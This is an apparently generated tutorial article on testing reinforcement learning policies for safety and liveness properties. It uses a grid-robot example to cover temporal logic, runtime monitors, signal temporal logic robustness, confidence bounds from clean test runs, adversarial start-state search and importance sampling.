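# Testing learned policies for qualitative invariants instead of average reward

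## Policies, runs and average reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent's designers assign a number, the reward, to the results of each decision, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The usual way to evaluate a trained agent is to run it many times, add up the reward in each run and average the totals.

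An agent can also be tested for qualitative invariants, which are yes-or-no properties that a correct agent must have on every run in scope. For example, a program that handles refunds must never pay twice on one order (a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens), and a warehouse robot must get to its charging station from wherever it is (a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens). An agent can collect nearly all the available reward and still lack such a property. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the research on checking these properties as fast-growing and conceptually fragmented. According to the survey, the practical reason for this research is that trained neural networks can behave unsafely under rare conditions, and trial runs alone cannot rule that out.

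### The parts of a decision process

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. A toy example has all its parts. A robot stands in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid. The top right cell is the goal and the bottom right cell is a pit. The robot's journey ends if it enters either. On each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was.

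The robot's cell is the state, and the four moves are the actions. The transition rule, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On this grid, every such probability is 0 or 1, so the environment is deterministic. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), requires only that a state include everything about the past that affects the future. The cell alone meets that requirement here. If the robot had a battery that could run flat, the state would also have to include the battery's charge.

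A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. On the grid, such a policy can be drawn as 98 arrows, one for each cell other than the goal and the pit. A random policy (most papers say "stochastic") may choose differently on two visits to the same cell. Randomness is useful in training because the agent has to try different actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a common method in which the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes an arbitrary one. The finished policy usually doesn't need to be random, since every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. In problems much larger than this grid, a neural network replaces the arrows, and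 a person can no longer inspect the policy one arrow at a time.

A run is one sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, that a policy produces in an environment. Papers also say trajectory, trace, rollout or episode. The state $s_0$ is the start state, and the start distribution $p_0$ gives the probability that a run begins in each state. On the grid, all 98 cells are equally likely. The probability of a particular run $\tau$ of $T$ steps is then a product:

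$$P(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Chance can enter a run through the start state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. With a deterministic policy on the deterministic grid, only the start cell is random, and it determines the rest of the run.

### Return and its mean

The return is the total reward of one run. Suppose the robot receives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, the pit included. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is

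$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation runs over all three sources of chance. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed. It also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, as long as the rewards themselves are bounded.

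When every run ends, $\gamma = 1$ is allowed and the return is the sum of the rewards. On the grid, each run then returns either 1 or 0, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and it stops getting better at escaping. A robot that wanders for 10,000 steps before it gets out receives the same return as one that walks straight to the exit.

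Nobody computes the expectation exactly in a large environment. The evaluator draws a start state, runs the policy, records the return, repeats this many times and averages. That is a Monte Carlo estimate of $J(\pi)$, and "average reward" will mean this mean return over many runs. (Murphy, like much of the theoretical literature, reserves the phrase for the reward per step in a task that never ends.)

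The principle behind judging agents by this one number is what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that people can express whatever they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. Murphy notes more cautiously that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". "Reach the goal from every start cell" is a fair test of the hypothesis, because an expectation weights each start cell by how often it comes up, while this requirement is broken if the agent fails from even one cell.

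### Known models and simulators

The kind of access a tester has to the environment also affects what they can find out. With a known model, they have the transition probabilities and can calculate with them. One example is *Frozen Lake*, a popular practice environment from the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium. It is a small grid with a goal and some holes, and its documentation gives the full maps and the probability of slipping.

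Often only a simulator is available, which can be run but has no readable transition rule. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) distinguishes three levels of access to a simulator. Under online access, which most reinforcement learning algorithms use, a run can begin only in a state from the start distribution. Local access also lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, for instance by saving the simulator's memory at that point. Random access allows a query about any state and action. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a variation in which runs may also begin from a second distribution that reaches parts of the environment the ordinary starts would miss.

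On the deterministic grid, a tester with a random-access simulator can build the whole transition table in 392 queries, one for each of the 4 moves in each of the 98 cells, and then knows as much as a tester with a model. This is harder in a stochastic environment. Under the definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each query returns one sampled next state, and no number of samples can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible.

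### Language models that call tools

A language model that searches databases or edits files fits the same scheme, except that it sees only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the environment's state consists of the databases, the workspace files and the tools. The model receives observations, which in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) are the dialogue, the descriptions of the available tools and the output of any tools it has already used. An action is a piece of text or a tool call, and executing the call is the transition. The policy takes the whole history so far as its input.

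*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) includes in the policy both the language model and its scaffold, the surrounding program that manages prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls, and treats the tools as part of the environment. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the objective as the same discounted sum of rewards that applies to robots. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) instead averages only the final reward of each run. If that reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of tasks completed.

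### A policy that succeeds from 96 cells out of 98

In one policy for the grid robot, the arrows in almost every cell point up until the top row, then right to the goal. The two exceptions are the bottom left corner cell, where the arrow points right, and the cell to its right, where the arrow points left. A robot that starts in either cell goes back and forth between them forever. No other route passes through these two cells, so the policy succeeds from the remaining 96, in 17 steps at most. A simulator with a step limit would cut the two endless runs short and record a return of 0 for each. Frozen Lake, for example, stops after 100 steps on its smaller map and 200 on its larger one.

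With uniform starts, the policy succeeds in 96/98 of runs, or 98.0%, and its undiscounted mean return is 0.980. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mean return drops to 0.905 because longer journeys count for less, though the robot still reaches the goal from the same cells. Both averages depend on the start distribution as well as the policy. The same policy would score 0 if every run began in the corner cell, but would succeed every time if they all began one cell higher.

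When a high mean is not enough, *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) proposes maximising the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold. For a delivery route with variable travel times, this can select a different policy from the one with the best mean. It makes no difference on the undiscounted grid, where returns are 0 or 1 and the probability of exceeding one half is again 98.0%.

The policy does not reach the goal from every start state, and failure from either of the two corner cells is enough to show this. Marzari and colleagues write their example of a requirement on whole runs in the same form, "for all start states in a given set", without probabilities. If runs started in one of these two cells only once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 49, the success rate would rise to 99.9%, but the policy would still not reach the goal from every start state.

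The robot might also have to succeed under every outcome of chance. On the deterministic grid, this adds nothing to the requirement about start states, but it matters if the floor is slippery. In one of the settings in Frozen Lake's documentation, the robot moves as intended with probability 3/4 and slips to each side with probability 1/8. In the cell just left of the pit, the arrow points up, so a slip to the right sends the robot into the pit. About one run in eight from that cell ends this way. The robot can also end up in the pit from six other cells in the bottom row, but the probability falls rapidly with distance. From the farthest cell, this takes at least seven slips to the right and happens in about one run in two million.

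Meanwhile, the two corner cells no longer trap the robot. Their arrows point sideways, so a slip there can carry the robot up and out of the cycle, and from the row above it reaches the goal with probability 1. Solving for the probabilities with no step limit gives an average success rate of 99.85%, up from 98.0% without the slippery floor. But the number of start cells with some probability of failure also rises, from two to seven.

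### What averages are good for

Average reward is still worth measuring. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) examines why one well-known training method works on some tasks and fails on others. It concludes that better average performance over more benchmarks is necessary for trust, even though averages can hide critical flaws.

Average reward is easy to estimate. The evaluator needs a simulator and a reward, and can treat the policy as a black box. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs and how much the returns vary, not on the size of the environment. At a success rate near 98%, 1,000 independent runs give a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, whether there are 98 start states or a billion.

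Average rewards also put different policies on one scale if the environment and the start distribution are the same. Results in reinforcement learning experiments vary a great deal, so these comparisons need some care. For comparisons across environments of unequal difficulty, Murphy passes on a recommendation to report the mean of the middle half of the results, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

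An average also measures degrees of quality, which a yes-or-no property cannot do. A policy that fails from two cells and a policy that fails from ninety both lack the property "reaches the goal from every start state", but their success rates are 98.0% and 8.2%. A developer halfway through training needs to know which of the two they have. With discounting, the average also reflects how quickly the policy reaches the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, three unnecessary steps on every successful run lower the grid robot's score by about 3%.

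## Stating a property exactly: safety, liveness and temporal logic

A tester needs a requirement that determines whether every possible run passes or fails, including runs nobody has thought of. "Never enter the pit" leaves open whether the rule still applies after the robot has reached the goal, and "eventually reach the charging station" leaves open whether a week is soon enough.

### Properties as sets of runs

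Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, containing exactly the runs that count as correct. A run that ends is treated as repeating its last state forever, so once the grid robot enters the goal, the rest of its run is goal, goal, goal, and so on. The sequences leave out actions, but a designer who needs them can record the latest action in the state.

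A program has a property if every run it can produce is in the property's set. The same test works for policies. On the deterministic grid, a deterministic policy produces 98 runs, one for each start cell. The property "reaches the goal" is the set of all sequences that contain the goal. The policy from the previous section produces 96 runs inside this set and two outside it, so it does not have the property.

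The simplest kind of property is a state invariant, a condition that must be true in every state of every run. "The robot is not in the pit" is a state invariant, and a tester can check it by looking at each state on its own. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, treats invariance as one of the two main concepts of program correctness, along with eventuality.

Other prohibitions involve several states. For example, it takes three consecutive states to break the rule "never step straight back to the cell you have just left". Designers can turn such a rule into a state invariant by adding memory to the state, in this case the last two cells.

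### Safety and liveness

Both of these prohibitions are safety properties. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at some identifiable step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the damage. Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states and $\beta$ any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

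For "never enter the pit", the first $i$ states are those up to and including the pit.

A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out. For every finite sequence of states $\alpha$, there is a continuation that puts the whole run in the set:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be extended to one that reaches the goal. The definition allows extensions that the environment makes impossible. For example, it allows the sequence "pit, goal" even if a robot in the pit can never get out. The classification therefore depends only on the property. A tester who knows that the robot can't leave the pit can also conclude that any run that enters the pit before reaching the goal will violate the property.

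Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "Reach the goal without entering the pit first" requires the agent to avoid the pit until it reaches the goal, which is a safety property, and to reach the goal eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

For any property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in $P$. This set contains $P$. It is a safety property, because any run outside it has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$. Let $L$ consist of all the runs in $P$ and all the runs outside $\bar{P}$. A run in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ must be in $P$, because the other members of $L$ all lie outside $\bar{P}$.

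It remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If a beginning has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside $\bar{P}$ and are therefore in $L$.

For the mixed requirement on the grid, the safety part is "never enter the pit before the goal", and "eventually reach the goal" can serve as the liveness part. The division is useful because the two parts need different proofs. One proves a safety property by finding a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step, and a liveness property by finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. The number of steps left to the goal is such a quantity from the 96 good cells, but no such quantity exists in the two-cell cycle.

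### What a finite run can settle

"Reach the goal within 17 steps" is a safety property, because once the robot has taken 17 steps without reaching the goal, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. Without the bound, the requirement is a liveness property, because the robot could still reach the goal later, however many steps it has already taken. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that requiring a system to respond to a request at some time is a classic liveness property, but that requiring the response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety.

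Some finite runs can also confirm that a property holds. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a classification that covers both confirming and refuting a property. It applies to the robots in these examples as follows.

| Requirement on a run | Can a finite part refute it? | Can a finite part confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the pit | Yes | No |
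| Eventually reach the goal | No | Yes |
| Reach the goal within 17 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Return to the charging station again and again, forever | No | No |

A simulator with a step limit therefore tests a bounded requirement, even if the specification has no bound. A run still going after 100 steps has failed "within 100 steps" but might yet satisfy "eventually". The bounded version is often what the designer wanted. *From Liveness to Promptness* points out that designers tend to write "eventually" when they mean "within some bound" that they haven't fixed, and that they often cannot accept unlimited waiting times. Someone still has to choose the bound. On the grid, a bound of 17 steps passes all 96 good start cells, while a bound of 16 fails the one directly above the corner, from which no robot could take fewer than 17 steps.

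A finite run can settle more questions if the tester knows more about the system. The grid robot's arrows never change and its floor is deterministic, so the first return to an earlier cell proves that the robot will repeat the same loop forever. This argument requires the tester to see the complete state. If a robot's battery level is hidden, two identical observations may come from different states.

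Yang and colleagues show that the difficulty also affects learning. Their example amounts to two buttons in an unfamiliar room. Each press of one button opens the way to the goal with probability $p$, and each press of the other drops the agent into a permanent trap with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent cannot tell the buttons apart until one of these events occurs, and the chance of that within $N$ presses is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. With 1,000 presses and $p$ at one in a million, that is about 0.1%. For any $N$ the designer chooses, $p$ can be so small that $N$ presses are far too few.

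The example works for both "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall into the trap". The general theorem is that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in any environment, with high probability and after finitely many interactions, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the requirement is met. Designers can avoid this restriction by assuming something about the environment, such as a lower bound on $p$.

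### Linear temporal logic

Sets of runs are exact but awkward to write down. Linear temporal logic is a compact notation for them. Pnueli adapted it in 1977 from an existing logic of tenses, with only the operators "eventually" and "always". *On the temporal analysis of fairness* added the operator "until" in 1980.

The smallest formulas are atomic propositions, which are true or false in a single state. On the grid, *goal* and *pit* are enough to begin with. For an agent built on a language model, a proposition might describe its latest tool call. The usual connectives join them: $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (implies). Four temporal operators relate one step of a run to the steps after it:

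- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.

The exact rule for "until" at step $i$ of a run $w$, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give it, is

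$$w,i \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \iff \exists k\ge i:\ w,k\models\psi \ \text{ and }\ w,j\models\varphi \text{ for all } i\le j<k$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, where $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ stands for $\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ stands for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so every formula defines a set of runs, which is a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

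The operators can be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy, and go to the break room at least once. The requirement for each office is $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{office}$, which means that at every step another visit is still to come. The conference room rule is $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{busy}\rightarrow\neg\mathit{conference})$, and the break room requirement is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{break}$.

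In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi examine the same formulas on finite runs. The rules barely change, except that the search for later steps stops at the last one, but this completely changes what some formulas mean. On a finite run, $\mathsf{GF}\varphi$ means only that $\varphi$ is true at the last step, because no steps follow it. A robot that recharges every hour therefore violates $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charger}$ if the run stops between visits, while one that recharges only at the last step satisfies it.

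The "next" formula $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is false at the last step for every $\varphi$, since no next step exists. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) also uses a weak version of the operator that is true at the last step.

The finite-run logic suits runs that have actually ended. If a step limit cuts a run short before the robot reaches the goal, $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ is false under this logic, even if the robot was one step away.

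### Three requirements on two runs

The grid robot should never enter the pit, should reach the goal and should never go round in a cycle. The first two requirements are $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{pit}$ and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$. For the third, let each cell $c$ other than the goal and the pit have its own proposition, true when the robot is there. The requirement is then one formula per cell:

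$$\mathsf{G}(c \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,c)$$

Whenever the robot is in $c$, it must not be in $c$ at any later step. The rule correctly counts bumping into a wall and staying in place as a violation, because fixed arrows would make the robot bump into the wall forever.

Column numbers start at the left and row numbers at the bottom, so the bottom left corner is (1,1) and the goal is (10,10). A robot that starts in (8,9) goes to (8,10), (9,10) and then the goal. A robot that starts in (1,1) goes to (2,1) and back to (1,1). The table below gives the verdicts after those three states.

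| Requirement | Run from (8,9) to the goal | First three states from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{pit}$ | Holds: the goal repeats forever | Open |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ | Holds: the goal comes at step 3 | Open |
| $\mathsf{G}(c\rightarrow\neg\mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,c)$ for every $c$ | Holds: no cell comes up twice | Violated: (1,1) comes up at steps 0 and 2 |

The rule against cycles is a safety property, so two steps are enough to refute it. It also makes the goal requirement easier to test. A robot that never revisits any of the 98 cells must enter the goal or the pit within 98 steps, so if it also avoids the pit, it must reach the goal. On this grid, the two safety requirements together imply the liveness requirement. This does not carry over to the slippery floor, where a robot may revisit a cell and still reach the goal, so the rule would reject good runs.

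Each of these formulas applies to a single run, so the tester checks that a property holds "from every start cell" by evaluating its formula on all 98 runs.

### From a formula to a monitor

Temporal formulas are useful in practice because a program can turn them into monitors. A monitor is a small machine that reads a run one state at a time and gives a verdict after each. Bauer and colleagues argue that it needs three verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

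For "reach the goal without entering the pit first", the formula is $\neg\mathit{pit}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{goal}$, and its monitor has three states. The monitor starts in "inconclusive" and stays there while the robot visits only ordinary cells. Entering the pit moves it to "false", and reaching the goal moves it to "true". It never leaves either state. Bauer and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a program must not start any parallel threads until it has finished initialising.

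The general construction translates the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read an infinite run and accept it if they can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. An algorithm then finds the states of each automaton from which it could still accept some run. If the first automaton can reach one of these states after reading a finite beginning, that beginning could still go on to satisfy the formula. The second automaton is used in the same way to check whether it could still go on to violate the formula. The monitor follows both automata at once and gives the verdict "false" if satisfaction has become impossible and "true" if violation has.

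In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Monitors for typical formulas are much smaller. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of common specification patterns, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

A monitor's verdict depends on how the requirement is written. The monitor for $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ remains inconclusive even when the robot is in the pit, because it is built from the formula alone, without the rules of the grid. The monitor for $\neg\mathit{pit}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{goal}$ reports the failure at once. A monitor is useless for $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charger}$ because every finite run is inconclusive.

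Gianola and colleagues extend early warning to formulas about data. In their example, a buying agent sees a stream of concert tickets and must keep a bookmark on the cheapest one so far. Suppose the specification also requires it to settle on one particular ticket, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket, it can no longer meet both requirements, and their kind of monitor can report the violation before the stream ends.

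### Signal temporal logic

The state of a physical robot consists largely of numbers, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced a variant of temporal logic for such quantities, now known as signal temporal logic. Its atomic propositions compare a number with a threshold, and its temporal operators can include a time window. In a typical requirement from a later article by the same two researchers, a signal $x$ must always stay between −6 and 6, and after each trigger it must settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

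Formulas in this logic also have a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates them. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives the rules for computing it. The robustness of $x<c$ is $c-x$, the distance from the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

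As an example, let a wheeled robot be $d$ metres from the edge of a pit and $g$ metres from its goal. It must stay at least 0.5 metres from the pit and come within 0.3 metres of the goal in 4 seconds:

$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,4]}(d\ge 0.5)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{F}_{[0,4]}(g\le 0.3)$$

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| $g$ | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
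| $d-0.5$ | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| $0.3-g$ | −3.7 | −2.8 | −1.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The lowest value of $d-0.5$ is 0.2 and the highest value of $0.3-g$ is 0.1. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.1. If the robot's closest distance to the pit had been 0.4 metres, the robustness would have been −0.1.

Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about this number. The first is that a run satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative, while 0 leaves the result undecided. The second is that the size of the number is a tolerance. In the example, any other run whose distances differ from these by less than 0.1 metres at every moment also satisfies the formula. A tester can therefore tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one, which a yes-or-no result does not show.

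The robustness value reflects only the most critical moment of a run, so a robot that passes 0.7 metres from the pit once can score the same as one that stays at that distance throughout. If one part of a formula is in metres and another in degrees, the choice of units can determine which part sets the result. Averaging robustness over many runs has the same weakness as average reward, because a single run at −0.1 barely changes the average of a hundred at 0.2. When a requirement applies to every run, the lowest value is the relevant one.

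Signal temporal logic cannot express every requirement about time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time a condition holds, summed over separate periods, as in "the motor may be above 80 degrees for at most ten minutes in any hour".

### Costs, probabilities and comparisons between runs

Safety requirements for learned policies often limit expected cost. For example, a designer may assign a cost of 1 to each time a robot hits a wall and require a mean cost of at most 1 per run. Suppose one policy hits a wall exactly once in every run, while another hits nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and hits a wall 100 times in the remaining run. Both meet the limit with a mean of 1, but both violate the property "never hit a wall".

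A bound on the probability of failure separates these two policies. If at most 1% of runs may include a collision, the second policy passes and the first fails every time. Yang and colleagues define a policy's value for a formula as the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Each run still either satisfies the formula or doesn't, but the policy only has to reach a required probability, so it can pass even if some of its runs fail. In probabilistic temporal logics, such bounds are part of the formula itself.

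Some requirements, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, compare runs with each other, so testing them takes at least two runs. For example, a policy that balances a pole on a cart should be symmetric: if the pole leans the other way, the policy should push the other way. No set of correct runs can express this. Suppose one policy always pushes towards the lean and another always pushes away from it. Both are symmetric, so the set would have to include all the runs of both. A third policy could copy the first when the pole leans left and the second when it leans right. Each of its runs would be in the set, but the policy would not be symmetric because it would push left in both cases.

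### Formulas that a bad policy satisfies

A policy can satisfy a formula and still do nothing useful. If all 98 arrows on the grid point left, the robot drives to the left wall and stays there. $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{pit}$ holds on all 98 runs, but the robot never reaches the goal, so $\neg\mathit{pit}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{goal}$ fails on all of them. Standing still is a common way to satisfy a prohibition, so a specification usually needs a liveness part or a deadline too.

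A formula can also hold because its condition never arises. $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{low}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger})$ requires a robot to go to its charger whenever its battery is low. If every test run begins with a full battery and lasts ten minutes, the battery never gets low and the formula is true on every run, even for a robot that cannot find the charger. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The tester can detect it by checking whether $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{low}$ is true on any of the same runs. If it is not, the runs provide no evidence about charging.

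Missing brackets can have the same effect. The office robot's rule was $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{busy}\rightarrow\neg\mathit{conference})$. Without the brackets, it is usually read as $(\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{busy})\rightarrow\neg\mathit{conference}$, which means that if the room is busy forever, the robot must not be in it at step 0. If the room is free even once, the robot satisfies this rule even if it enters during meetings.

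The two parts of "until" are also easy to put in the wrong order. De Giacomo and Vardi define the operator correctly in symbols but swap the parts when they explain it in words. For the grid robot, the swapped formula is $\mathit{goal}\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\mathit{pit}$, which is true at step 0 of every run that does not begin in the pit, so every policy satisfies it from all 98 start cells. A tester who first tries the formula on a run that should fail, such as one from the robot whose arrows all point left, will notice the mistake immediately.

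## Why a high average does not establish a property

A policy can score close to the maximum average reward and still break a requirement that applies to every run. The argument has three premises:

1. The mean return weights each start state by how often runs begin there.
2. A requirement on every run is false if a single run breaks it.
3. An evaluation has finitely many runs, and all of them may miss the start states from which the policy fails.

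The first two premises imply that a policy can have a nearly perfect mean and still fail from some start state, like the grid robot that succeeds from 96 of 98 cells. The third implies that such a failure is possible even when the test result is perfect.

A policy that sometimes fails can get a perfect average in testing. Suppose a run returns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting. If there are finitely many start states, an expected return of exactly 1 means that the policy succeeds with probability 1 from every start state that has nonzero probability. But evaluators only have an estimate of the expected return, and a policy that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

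### What a clean test shows

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

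The rule assumes that test runs start in the same states as runs in real use, and with the same frequencies. If the grid robot's owner always put it down in the bottom left corner, we would learn little about its behavior in use from a test with uniform starts, even one without failures.

Random starts are also an inefficient way to test a small environment. On the deterministic grid, 98 runs from random cells miss both bad cells with probability $(96/98)^{98}$, or about 13%. Starting one run from each cell takes the same number of runs and is certain to find both. Most neural policies work in environments with far too many states to start a run from each one.

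### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly random testing can fail by measuring the failure rates of policies that were already very reliable. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing, starting from one of about 60 million standing poses. The reward was proportional to the height of its head, and the episode ended with a large penalty if the head dropped below 0.7 metres.

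They trained five agents for just under 300,000 episodes each and took the most reliable version of each one. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 1,000 random episodes would have seen a fall with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.9\%$$

In the other 99.1% of such evaluations, the policy would have appeared flawless. Even with 300,000 episodes, more than in all of training, the problem would have gone undetected 6.5% of the time.

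Uesato and colleagues wanted to run the agent only from poses where it was likely to fall. A neural network can learn to predict such poses, but it needs examples of falls, and the finished agent produced almost none. They therefore trained the network on data left over from the agent's training, when earlier versions had fallen much more often. The network used the start pose, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions to estimate the probability of a fall.

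The search then drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The second task was a car-racing simulator, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the median results for five agents on each task.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random starts | Episodes to a failure, predicted starts | Median reduction |
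|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the method was 61 times faster.

A simpler approach is to rerun the start poses from which the agent fell during training. Finding a failure this way took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent. For one agent it found no failures, because that agent had learned to handle all of those poses, though it still fell from others.

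The predictor has a similar weakness. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, it works only if the finished agent fails in situations like those where its predecessors failed. If training has created a new kind of failure, the search may miss it. Finding a failure therefore shows that the agent lacks the property, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent has it.

### Importance sampling

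A tester who deliberately picks bad start states can't read the failure rate off the results. Importance sampling corrects for the choice. Let $p_0$ be the real start distribution and $q$ the one the tester uses. The tester draws $n$ start states $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ from $q$, records $c_t = 1$ if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_0(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

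Each failure counts for less if the tester made its start state more likely. The expected value of $\hat{P}$ equals the true failure rate as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to every start state from which the policy can fail.

Suppose a tester suspects the two bad cells on the grid. They start a quarter of the runs in each and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 96 cells. Each suspect cell is now chosen with probability 1/4 instead of 1/98, so a failure there gets a weight of 4/98. About half the runs fail, so the weighted average is about 2/98, the true failure rate. Uniform starts would need 48 times as many runs for the same precision.

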